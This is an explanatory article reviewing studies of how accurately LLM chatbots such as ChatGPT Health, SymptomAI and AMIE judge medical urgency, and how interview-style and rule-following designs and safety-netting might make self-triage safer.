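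In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a hospital doctor who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, goes further and advises patients not to use publicly available LLMs for diagnosis or triage for now. The Oxford trial only partly supports this advice. Chatbot users were worse than people who searched the web at naming what might be wrong, including the dangerous possibilities. But they chose the right level of care about as often, so switching from a chatbot to a web search would not clearly help people decide when to see a doctor.

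The trial's most obvious limitation is that all three models date from 2024. OpenAI told The Star that it had phased out the version in the trial, and that its current models were significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether the people using them will do better too. There is still little direct evidence on this. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mainly on what people said they thought or did.

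More follow-up questions should reduce the first loss, but a rough calculation suggests that they would not be enough on their own. If a newer chatbot always got all the relevant details, a relevant condition might come up in 95% of conversations. If people still included only half of these suggestions in their answers, about 48% of people would name a relevant condition, almost exactly the estimate for the control group in 2024. To do clearly better than a web search, the chatbot would also have to make its main conclusion much harder to overlook. A model that has more information about the case may well do this, because it can give one answer instead of several.

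Better communication would help less with the disposition, because the models were often wrong about it even with all the facts. GPT-4o, the best of the three models in the Oxford trial at choosing a disposition, was still wrong more than a third of the time when it had the doctors' full description of the case. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, suggested to The Star that models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports and get little practice in the judgement that doctors develop through experience. The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, shows that the problem continued after the 2024 models.

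## How well chatbots judge urgency

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai began testing ChatGPT Health on patient cases two days after OpenAI launched it in January 2026, and published the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote out each case in full, including the kind of detail that people in the Oxford trial often left out, to measure how well the chatbot judged urgency when it had the facts.

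### The ChatGPT Health test

The researchers wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine, ranging from a sore throat to a hot, swollen joint. Each case had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood tests and oxygen levels, for a total of 60 vignettes. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient passed on a misleading opinion about the symptoms, and whether insurance, transport or work made it hard to get care. Each of these four details had two options, so there were 16 variants of every vignette and 960 responses in all.

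Every prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its answer briefly, state its confidence and choose one of four letters: A for monitoring the problem at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department immediately. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

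Three doctors on the team used clinical guidelines to set the right answers. They accepted only one letter for half of the vignettes, the "clear" cases, and either of two neighbouring letters for the other half, the "edge" cases. ChatGPT Health chose the right letter in 66% of its responses to the clear cases.

| Right answer (clear cases) | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
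| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Two of these figures, 35% and 48%, are easy to misread in the paper's abstract, which gives them just after mentioning "the most dangerous failures", although both are the shares that ChatGPT Health got right. The chatbot misclassified 65% of non-urgent cases, but TechBriefly (2026) reported 35%. Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, reported the result correctly. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in every emergency it under-triaged, but a newsletter post, You Can Know Things' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, claimed that over half of the emergencies "were told to stay home".

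The over-triage was mostly mild. When ChatGPT Health was too cautious with people who could have stayed at home, it usually recommended a scheduled appointment, and it never sent them to the emergency department. It judged 66% of the non-urgent cases correctly when test results were included, but only 5% when it was given symptoms alone. In one case, a 24-year-old had a slight fever and had had a sore throat for three days. ChatGPT Health said the patient could stay at home in all 16 variants that included a negative strep test. Without the test, 13 of the 16 answers recommended seeing a doctor, often to check for strep. Whether those answers were errors is debatable, because the researchers removed the evidence that the illness was harmless without changing the answer they counted as correct. But most people with a sore throat have no test result to type in, so they are likely to get the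 more cautious advice.

In the edge cases, 96% of ChatGPT Health's answers fell within the acceptable range. When both C and D were acceptable, it chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, so it was little help in spotting mistakes.

### Two conditions behind the 52%

The emergency figure comes from four vignettes describing two patients, each with and without test results. One is a 36-year-old who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who is very thirsty and slightly nauseous because of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Each vignette had 16 variants, giving 64 responses, and the urgency level was too low in 33 of them.

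Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In the version with findings, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast and lose carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean they are tiring. ChatGPT Health described the raised level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but gave more weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

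The other five were ketoacidosis cases, all in the version with laboratory results. Given symptoms alone, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department every time. When given the results as well, it sometimes correctly identified mild ketoacidosis but then treated normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring. Normal results can therefore make a chatbot's advice on an emergency worse, though the overall difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

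One of the journal's reviewers objected that the study included too few emergencies. The researchers responded by adding stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. ChatGPT Health was right in all 128 responses to these cases. Including the original emergencies, it made 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. After seeing the new cases, the reviewer noted that asthma had caused most of the original errors, and that the study's 960 responses were weaker evidence than they appeared, because most of the variations hardly changed the advice.

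How often ChatGPT Health misjudges real emergencies depends on which emergencies people bring to it, so neither 52% nor 17% is a good estimate. People with obvious emergencies tend to call an ambulance, but someone who has been wheezing since breakfast and can still talk might well ask a chatbot whether to wait. The asthma case may therefore matter more in practice than its one-in-six share of the conditions suggests.

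### When a friend says it's nothing

Half of the variants included a misleading opinion, such as a false alarm or "My friend said it's nothing serious". This tested for anchoring, the tendency of an early suggestion to pull later judgements towards it.

These remarks made a difference only in the edge cases. In those cases, the advice differed from the baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with a remark and 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one, a fourfold difference. The odds ratio, which compares odds instead of percentages, is about 4.5 when calculated directly from these counts, but the published figure is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares variants of the same case, and some cases changed much more readily than others.

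Medical Brief reported that the chatbot was "nearly 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms" after a reassuring remark. It treated an odds ratio of 11.7 as a ratio of probabilities and was also partly wrong about the direction. The remarks included false alarms as well as false reassurance, so the ratio measures how easily an outside opinion changes the advice in either direction. Of the 40 changes, with and without a remark, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care.

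Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, a remark had no significant effect. In their reply to the journal's reviewers, the researchers suggest that a friend's opinion has less influence when the clinical signs are strong. Even so, many people would mention that their husband thinks it is a pulled muscle, and in a borderline case that could decide whether they go to hospital tonight or see a doctor tomorrow.

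The patient's race, sex and difficulties in getting care had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out bias. The results are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

### The same cases without the letters

According to Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, much of the 52% depends on telling the chatbot to reply with a single letter and ask no questions, which people at home don't do. The results of their two studies support different conclusions.

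For the first, they had LLMs write 17 new scenarios under a doctor's direction and gave them to five models. With an exam-style prompt like the original, the models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time, compared with 70.1% when the messages sounded like a patient's and the models could answer freely. The difference was much larger in a separate test on an asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

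This seemed to show that chatbots give better advice than their letter answers suggest. The title of an earlier version of the paper blamed the evaluation format and "not model capability". The second study led the researchers to soften this by adding the word "only".

In that study, researchers gave the 60 original vignettes, without the added remarks or obstacles, to six models, all newer than the one behind ChatGPT Health in January. An LLM rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words without changing any facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites. Two other LLM graders converted the free-text answers into letters.

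The six models scored 81.8% with the original prompt and 78.7% with the patient's wording and free-text answers. They scored highest, at 84.4%, when given the patient's wording and required to answer with a letter. Removing the answer format from the original prompt made almost no difference overall.

The next table shows how often the models chose the emergency department for the four emergency vignettes. Where the two graders disagreed, it gives both counts.

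| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words and a letter | Six models, patient's words and free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Asthma with findings | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
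| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Under-triage overall | 52% | 17% | 21% | 50% |

Free text brought the newer models back to almost exactly the rate in the headlines. The graders scored every one of these low answers as a C, but the advice was to be seen the same day. The original scale has no letter for same-day care and goes from C, a doctor within 24–48 hours, to the emergency department now. A typical reply told the diabetic patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice like this last step.

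Part of the difference arises when a model has to give its answer as a single letter. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a related paper from the same group, examined activity inside smaller models that researchers can inspect. Patterns linked to medical concepts were active while the models read the case, whatever the answer format, but inactive when the models produced a letter.

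Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a strong case against treating 52% as the rate at which chatbots in general miss emergencies. With the same models and the same medical facts, the rate they measured varied from 17% to 50% depending on the format. They can't tell how much of this variation came from changes in the advice rather than from the scoring, because each format produced new answers.

The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in their region, so their results don't refute the findings against it. In the Mount Sinai data, it under-triaged one of the four plain emergency vignettes. That rate is a fairer comparison with the researchers' 17% than the 52% from all 16 variants, but it is based on only four answers. ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on all 60 plain vignettes, only slightly below the newer models' 81.8%. The variants can also cause errors in a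 newer model. When the researchers ran all 16 variants of the two symptom-only emergencies, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time, but Claude Opus did so for only 7 of the asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants.

The same-day advice also does not excuse the original answers. ChatGPT Health chose the letter for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and a patient who took it literally could wait two days with worsening asthma. In free text, the newer models told the same patient to be seen within hours.

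### Why doctors disagree about the right answer

The doctor who checked the graders' work for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma patient necessarily had to go to the emergency department. Among 15 answers that had already caused disagreement, the doctor's choice fell within the Mount Sinai range only six times. The sample was deliberately difficult and only one doctor reviewed it, but the result raises the possibility that some of the chatbots' "errors" are disagreements between doctors.

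The three Mount Sinai doctors agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). However, they all had the same guidelines and could choose two neighbouring levels when choosing only one seemed too strict. Agreement was much lower in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), which asked 50 clinicians to choose a single level for each of 112 psychiatric cases. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed 63% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Agreement on physical complaints may be better, since doctors can rely more on measurements.

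Choosing a level of care partly means predicting how the illness will develop. Most people with the asthma patient's symptoms would recover after taking steroid tablets, but a few would struggle to breathe during the night. Two doctors could agree that the risk is 2% and still disagree about whether it justifies a night in a crowded emergency department. Their experience may also influence them, because emergency doctors see more of the attacks that go badly and GPs see more of those that settle.

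The right answer also depends on what is open. On a Tuesday morning, a clinic that can measure oxygen levels and give inhaled treatment within two hours may be enough for the asthma patient. On a Saturday night, the emergency department may be the only place that can do either. If a vignette leaves out the day of the week and the nearest clinic, it doesn't contain enough information to determine the right answer, even if it gives the patient's age, symptoms and blood results.

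Published accuracy scores usually don't show such disagreements between doctors. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, in most studies since 2015 two doctors have rated each case separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) used this method in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* and note that finding the true answer would require examinations, laboratory tests, imaging and long-term follow-up.

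This limits the score a chatbot can reasonably be expected to reach. If two doctors agree on 63% of cases, a chatbot that agrees with each of them just as often will score 63% against either one, and it would be unfair to call it worse than a doctor. Errors of two or three levels are much harder to explain as differences of opinion. Chatbots made no such errors on emergencies in either the Mount Sinai test or the psychiatric test. The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, always by one level.

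### Tests with everyday cases

The Mount Sinai vignettes were meant to be difficult, so they can't show how well a chatbot handles the usual mix of complaints. Kopka, He and Feufel used 45 descriptions that people had posted online when they were unsure whether to seek care. They chose the cases to match how often emergencies, routine problems and minor complaints occur among people who look for such advice. Each of 22 ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.2, classified every case ten times as needing emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care.

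The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models did no better overall. Their main fault was over-triage. GPT-5.2 with reasoning on gave 217 wrong answers out of 450, and all but one recommended more urgent care than the case needed. It recommended self-care in only about 1% of the cases where it was enough. A chatbot that sends almost everyone to a doctor gives little help to someone deciding whether to go. The best model on self-care cases, o4-mini-high, got only 48% of them right.

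Twenty of the 22 models recognised both emergencies every time. The other two, GPT-5 with and without reasoning, each missed one of them in a few attempts. But two emergencies are too few to contradict the Mount Sinai result. Another small comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergencies to hospital. The online symptom checker of NHS 111, England's urgent-care helpline, missed one, acute glaucoma, although it recommended a call with a nurse. Both chatbots over-triaged a kidney infection.

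Some models' advice also varied from one attempt to the next. In 20 of the 45 cases, o4-mini-high was right on some attempts and wrong on others. When Kopka and colleagues took the least urgent of each model's ten answers, average accuracy rose by 4 percentage points because the models were so cautious. They warn users against doing this, since it could miss an emergency. A worried person who keeps asking until a reassuring answer appears is doing much the same thing. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese vignettes, found that adjusting a model's settings to make its answers more repeatable did not stop it from under-triaging cases with red flags.

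OpenAI's own measurements are more favourable. In June 2026 the company announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available on its free plan, performed about as well on health questions as its more expensive reasoning models. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* cites further company figures, including a 71% fall in the rate of incorrect health statements over two months. These evaluations use realistic conversations and cover accuracy and clarity as well as whether the advice is urgent enough, so a model can improve a good deal on them without becoming much better at deciding who should stay at home.

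Some developers are trying models that give a probability for each level of care instead of writing a reply, which makes them easier to evaluate. Bontrup (2026) tested 16 of these in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*. The best triaged 72.1% of invented cases correctly, but on 10,000 real cases the highest agreement with an existing triage algorithm was 56.1%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the algorithm can be wrong. Even so, a good score on invented cases doesn't guarantee similar results with real ones.

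### Advice as the patient says more

OpenAI objected mainly that the Mount Sinai test didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had built it for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context. That is a fair criticism of the test, but the design helps patients only if the chatbot asks those questions when it needs to.

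*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested how well models judge urgency as a patient reveals more. It divided each of 500 cases, drawn from medical conversations and patients' written questions, into up to three stages, with new information at each one. In one case, a patient first describes severe abdominal pain two weeks earlier, frequent urination and continuing back pain. The patient then adds that a clinic found blood in their urine and that they feel faint when standing up, so the right advice becomes urgent care.

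Each stage has four possible next steps, one of which is to ask for more information. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 269 stages from 123 cases they had set aside. They first sent only the patient's words, then repeated the test with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do. The models chose the right step between 33% and 52% of the time without the instruction, and between 46% and 64% of the time with it.

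| Right next step | Chosen without the instruction | Chosen with the instruction | Most common mistake with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | 19.0% | 33.5% | Recommending non-urgent care |
| Self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% | Recommending non-urgent care |
| Non-urgent professional care | 47.8% | 73.4% | Asking for more information |
| Urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% | Recommending non-urgent care |

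The models were much better at identifying urgent cases than at detecting when they needed more information. Even with the instruction, they skipped the necessary question two times out of three and usually told the patient to see a doctor at some point. That advice can end the conversation before the patient mentions the symptom that makes the case urgent.

The models' advice improved as patients revealed more. In the public half of the test cases, average accuracy with the instruction was 58.4% across all stages and 73.9% at the final stage, when the models had all the information. Part of this gain came from the mix of cases, because the right response at early stages is more often to ask a question, which the models did worst. They got every stage right in only 34.9% of cases.

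At each stage, Hua and colleagues sent the model a single message containing everything the patient had revealed so far, without the model's earlier replies. Their test therefore can't show whether a chatbot sticks to its first impression after giving advice. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), which uses conversations between emergency department nurses and patients, suggests this is a real risk. It found that models relied too heavily on the patient's first complaint and made poor use of later information.

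The reference answers in CARE-Bench also have a weaker basis than those in the Mount Sinai test. GPT-5.5 drafted and reviewed the cases, a doctoral student in public health checked the ones it flagged, and a medical trainee handled those that needed clinical judgement. GPT-5.5 also classified the next step each reply recommended, though two human reviewers agreed with it on 85% and 95% of a sample. A limit on reply length may have cut off some replies before the main recommendation.

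The models also made very different kinds of mistakes, which the average doesn't show. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in about 10% of the urgent stages, but it recommended professional care in 57% of the stages where self-care or a question was the right step. Gemini Pro recommended professional care in only 15% of those stages, but it failed to recommend urgent care in 37% of the urgent ones. Neither a specialist medical model nor an expensive general one was reliably better.

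A reply can also contain all the right advice and still be hard to use. When the researchers typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT, it first recommended sitting down and sipping water. It then gave a long list of symptoms that would justify an ambulance, including an irregular heartbeat and loss of coordination, followed by a list of common causes. It waited until the end to ask whether the room was spinning, whether the user had eaten and whether they could walk steadily. A nurse on the phone would probably have started with those questions.

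## Safer designs: chatbots that ask the questions, and routes to human care

By default, users lead most chatbot conversations. In a model-led interview, the program asks about the complaint before giving advice, much as a doctor or triage nurse would. After giving advice, some designs also send the conversation to a clinician or tell the user what to watch for.

### One sore back, two conversations

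Suppose Nadia, 44, hurt her lower back lifting boxes when she moved house five days ago. She types that her back is killing her and asks which stretches would help. A typical chatbot might suggest three stretches, a hot-water bottle and ibuprofen, and add at the bottom that she should see a doctor if she notices numbness or bladder problems. That is reasonable advice for what she wrote, since most back pain after lifting gets better without treatment.

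An interview about the same back would bring out more.

| Topic | What Nadia would answer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Five days ago, but much worse since last night | Something has changed |
| Location | Lower back, now shooting down both legs | Pain down one leg is common with a slipped disc; pain down both is more worrying |
| Severity | 7 out of 10 | Little, because harmless back pain can hurt as much |
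| Associated symptoms | Trouble starting to pee since this morning | She had blamed the painkillers |
| Red flags | Numb between the legs | With the other answers, a possible emergency |

These answers suggest cauda equina syndrome, in which a slipped disc or something else squeezes the nerves that serve the bladder, bowels and legs. Nadia needs a hospital scan that day, because a delay can cause permanent damage. She had no reason to connect her bladder with her back. The warning below the stretches would help only if she read that far and recognised her own symptom.

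The first four topics suit almost any complaint, but red flags differ from one complaint to the next. A chatbot with only a general list of questions could take a careful history of Nadia's pain and still miss the numbness. The order of the questions also matters, and a triage nurse asks about emergencies first because the other answers can wait.

### Google's SymptomAI study

In the largest test of model-led interviewing, Breda and colleagues offered an experimental chatbot called SymptomAI to Fitbit users in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026. About 40,000 people enrolled, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation about symptoms they chose to report. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of the chatbot, which all used Gemini 2.0 Flash but had different instructions.

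| Version | Main instructions |
|---|---|
| User-led | Respond as usual, but only about health |
| Fixed questions | Work through a set list, including location, onset, severity, what helps and existing conditions |
| Flexible questions | Cover similar ground in its own words and skip what doesn't apply |
| Own questions, running list | Choose the questions and show five possible causes after each answer |
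| Own questions, final list | Choose the questions and show five possible causes only at the end |

An answer counted as correct if the chatbot's first five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant reported receiving from a health professional. The four versions that asked for more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one, and each one's advantage was statistically significant. The two that followed standard history-taking questions were right 77.5% of the time and the two that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 28% is a relative gain, which would put the user-led version's accuracy at about 59%, or a gap in percentage points, which would put it at about 47%.

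Better questions may not explain the whole gain. The four interview versions were instructed to finish with five possible diagnoses, while the user-led version only had to provide a list, and a list of two has fewer chances of a match than a list of five.

Asking many questions at once doesn't work well either. In one conversation that clinicians rated as poor, a participant typed only "fatigue". The chatbot replied with four questions, and the participant answered "headache". The chatbot then asked five more about the headache, and the participant added only that the fatigue had lasted about a year and sometimes interfered with daily life. The participant's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid. The interview versions could ask no more than two questions per message.

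Three family doctors took part in a further comparison on 517 cases. For each case, two of them read the conversation, with SymptomAI's suggestions removed, and wrote their own differential diagnoses, which are lists of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The third doctor ranked the three lists without knowing who had written them, and put SymptomAI's first in more than half of the cases, where chance would give a third. SymptomAI's lists were also more likely than the doctors' to contain the reported diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 2.56. Because the comparison was paired, this means that when only one of two lists contained the diagnosis, it was SymptomAI's about 72% of the time. SymptomAI's advantage came from cases where the doctors did not feel confident, and the two did about equally well on the rest.

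The doctors were at a serious disadvantage because they had to diagnose people from interviews somebody else had conducted, and could not ask their own questions, see the patient or look anything up. Breda and colleagues think this made little difference, since SymptomAI also did better than them on the conversations with the most complete information. But the study can't show how the doctors would have done with their own interviews.

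The reported diagnoses are also uncertain. Fewer than one participant in ten supplied a usable one, and some may have misunderstood what their doctor told them. Others had lived with a chronic illness for years and probably knew which symptoms to mention. Google makes the underlying model, and its employees did the research. The result seems to hold beyond Fitbit users, however. An automated grader put SymptomAI's accuracy at 73% for the 1,228 Fitbit users with a usable diagnosis and 78% for 1,509 people from a general US panel, although the panel described their symptoms in a questionnaire instead of a chat.

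Those scores count a case as correct if any of five suggestions is right. SymptomAI's first suggestion was right for only 43% of the Fitbit users, and for heart and circulation problems, all five suggestions missed the reported diagnosis in 30% of cases. A person at home would also have to decide which of the five to take seriously, and people in the Oxford trial found that hard.

For self-triage, the study's main limitation is that it measured diagnosis, not the choice of care. The instructions for the interview versions leave urgency until the end, when the chatbot should recommend immediate care if the symptoms or a possible diagnosis clearly call for it. None of them includes a step to rule out dangerous causes first. Unless the model departed from its instructions, someone with crushing chest pain could answer several rounds of questions about what makes it better or worse before the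 chatbot mentioned an ambulance.

Even a correct diagnosis can come with vague advice. In a conversation that the clinicians rated highly, a participant reported cloudy urine, a constant urge to pee and pain of 3 out of 10. SymptomAI correctly ranked a urinary tract infection first but recommended medical attention "as soon as possible", which could mean seeing a pharmacist in the afternoon or going to an emergency department at night.

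### What good questions can achieve without a lay user

Microsoft has tested an AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, that chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. King and Nori (2025) report in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. It also reached the correct diagnosis more cost-effectively.

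AI systems can evidently choose useful questions, at least for diagnosis. But Microsoft used case records, which supply the result of any test the system orders. A real patient may be embarrassed, forget when the pain began or answer only the first of two questions. And although a chatbot can ask Nadia about numbness, it can't scan her spine. Microsoft's results are therefore better evidence of what a model could do with good information than of what it would do with the information it could get from Nadia.

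### Chatbots that follow written rules

A model that chooses its own questions can leave out an important one. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this with TriageMD, a chatbot that must follow one of the American Medical Association's 100 flowcharts. One part picks a chart based on the person's age, sex and opening statement. A second part interprets each reply and moves to the next step only after a clear yes or no. A third puts the chart's questions into friendly language. The final advice comes from the chart, so doctors can audit it.

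The system chose the right chart for 84.7% of opening statements. A simpler search put the right chart among its top three 95.3% of the time, and Liu and colleagues suggest showing users those three as well. That would catch many errors, but users would again have to pick the right chart themselves.

Once it had the right chart, TriageMD handled 99.1% of 37,200 replies acceptably, which included asking again when a reply was unclear. It made errors more often on short replies such as "nope" (1.9%) than on detailed ones (0.35%). If each of eight replies in a conversation has a 0.9% risk of error, about 7% of conversations would contain at least one. When errors in choosing a chart are also counted, roughly 79% of conversations would have no mistakes. TriageMD cannot detect when it has followed the wrong chart.

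No patients took part in these tests. LLMs wrote the opening statements from descriptions of the charts, so the statements probably matched the charts better than real people's would. Liu and colleagues tested whether the system followed the charts but did not test whether its advice suited the patient. When no chart fits, TriageMD tells the person to seek medical attention. That is the safer mistake, but it over-triages anyone with an unusual and trivial complaint.

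In *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), an LLM follows 314 guidelines written for nurses who triage patients by phone. Each guideline lists questions in order of urgency, from those where a "yes" would justify an ambulance to those where it fits self-care, and the first "yes" determines the recommended level of care. On 566 invented cases, the system chose the right level of care 95% of the time, while the same model, GPT-5.2, scored 47% without the guidelines. Over-triage fell from 44% to 2% with the guidelines. On a subset of 50 cases, the system scored 98% and a panel of five expert nurses scored 94.4%.

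This comparison favours the system, because the team behind the guidelines designed each case to test a particular question in them. A model that has never seen the guidelines may give sensible advice that doesn't match them. Even so, the striking fall in over-triage suggests that explicit rules for when self-care is enough could reduce needless referrals without simply making the model less cautious.

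The bigger obstacle to using such a system at home is that it works from a nurse's written notes and treats anything the notes don't mention as absent. If a nurse's notes on a sore back don't mention numbness, the nurse has probably asked about it, but Nadia's first message doesn't mention it only because nobody has asked her. A system for the public would have to ask her the red-flag questions before applying the rules.

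### Interviews before a doctor's appointment

Some researchers have tested chatbots on people who already have a visit booked, which avoids the question of whether a chatbot should replace one. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults at a primary care clinic in Boston talked to AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE chooses its next question using a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information. Before it offers possible diagnoses, it summarises what the patient has said and asks for corrections.

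A physician watched every conversation live over a video call and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the chatbot might cause harm, or if the patient asked. No physician had to stop one, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. More importantly, clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care. The study therefore shows that AMIE could interview such patients under close supervision without obvious harm, but not that it would recognise an emergency in someone using it at home.

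The supervisors did step in with remarks three times. Once they asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another time they clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third case they corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The first two remarks concerned the parts of the conversation that matter most in self-triage.

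Eight weeks after the visits, the researchers checked the patients' records. AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases they analysed, and AMIE had put it first in 56%. Other doctors, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, found its care plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the clinic's staff, but less practical and less cost-effective. Neither the patients nor their doctors saw AMIE's plans, so the study did not test what patients would do with them.

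The interviews sometimes revealed that patients wanted to discuss something other than the reason in the clinic's records. This happened with two people who had to leave the study because they brought up a pregnancy or a mental health problem, which the study excluded. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer and had to speak English, and some needed a lot of help to connect. The people who would find an interview hardest may therefore be missing from the results.

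A second Google project has the more modest aim of helping people get more out of a doctor's visit. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 US adults held 866 conversations in the Google Health app. Some used an ordinary chatbot with minimal instructions. The rest used one of two versions of a chatbot that gathered information, explained what to expect and built a list of questions for the doctor. All three chatbots ran on the same model.

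Among the people who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% of those with the structured chatbot felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57.0% of the others, and 81.4% felt they knew what to ask, compared with 67.1%. Doctors who reviewed some of the completed conversations rated every step as safe in 93.7% of the structured ones and 96.4% of the ordinary ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 59 people reported on a visit within two weeks, too few to show whether the preparation helped during the visit.

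Tan and colleagues also found no significant link between how useful patients found a conversation and how good the doctors thought it was. A company that adjusts its chatbot to users' ratings could therefore make it more popular without improving its medical content.

The study provides little evidence on escalation. Most people were preparing for specialist appointments, check-ups or visits about chronic conditions, and only 14% of conversations concerned a visit to a primary care doctor for a new problem. Everyone saw an on-screen message to call emergency services in an emergency, and the instructions for one version included examples of how to tell expected symptoms from red flags. But the researchers did not measure whether anyone who needed urgent care got it sooner.

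### Safety-netting and handover

Even a good interview describes a complaint at only one moment. If Nadia had asked two days earlier, when she had no numbness or bladder trouble, the right advice might have been to keep moving and take painkillers. Safety-netting would have protected her by also telling her to go to an emergency department the same day if she became numb between the legs or had trouble peeing, and to see a doctor if the pain had not improved after a few weeks. "See a doctor if it gets worse" is much less useful, because Nadia might take "worse" to mean only more pain.

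The urgent-care notice in SymptomAI concerns symptoms a person already has, while safety-netting concerns symptoms that may come later. The visit-preparation chatbot came closer to safety-netting because it had instructions to help users think about what they would do if a treatment failed or their condition got worse. Users could then ask the doctor, who would be in a better position to answer.

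In the earlier example of 1,000 people with a 2% chance of serious disease, the better chatbot wrongly reassured four of the 20 who were seriously ill. If clear safety-netting instructions brought two of those four to a doctor in time, the number of dangerous mistakes would halve. If the instructions also sent a tenth of the 784 correctly reassured people to a doctor, there would be about 78 extra visits, or 39 for each serious case caught. Instructions that named specific red flags would probably cause fewer needless visits than a general warning.

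Neither the visit-preparation study nor the Boston study compared chatbots with and without safety-netting. A useful trial would randomly assign people to one or the other, then check whether safety-netting led those whose symptoms got worse to seek care sooner. It could also test reminders, since a nurse who is worried about a caller can ring back the next morning, while a chatbot's advice usually stays in a conversation that the user may never reopen.

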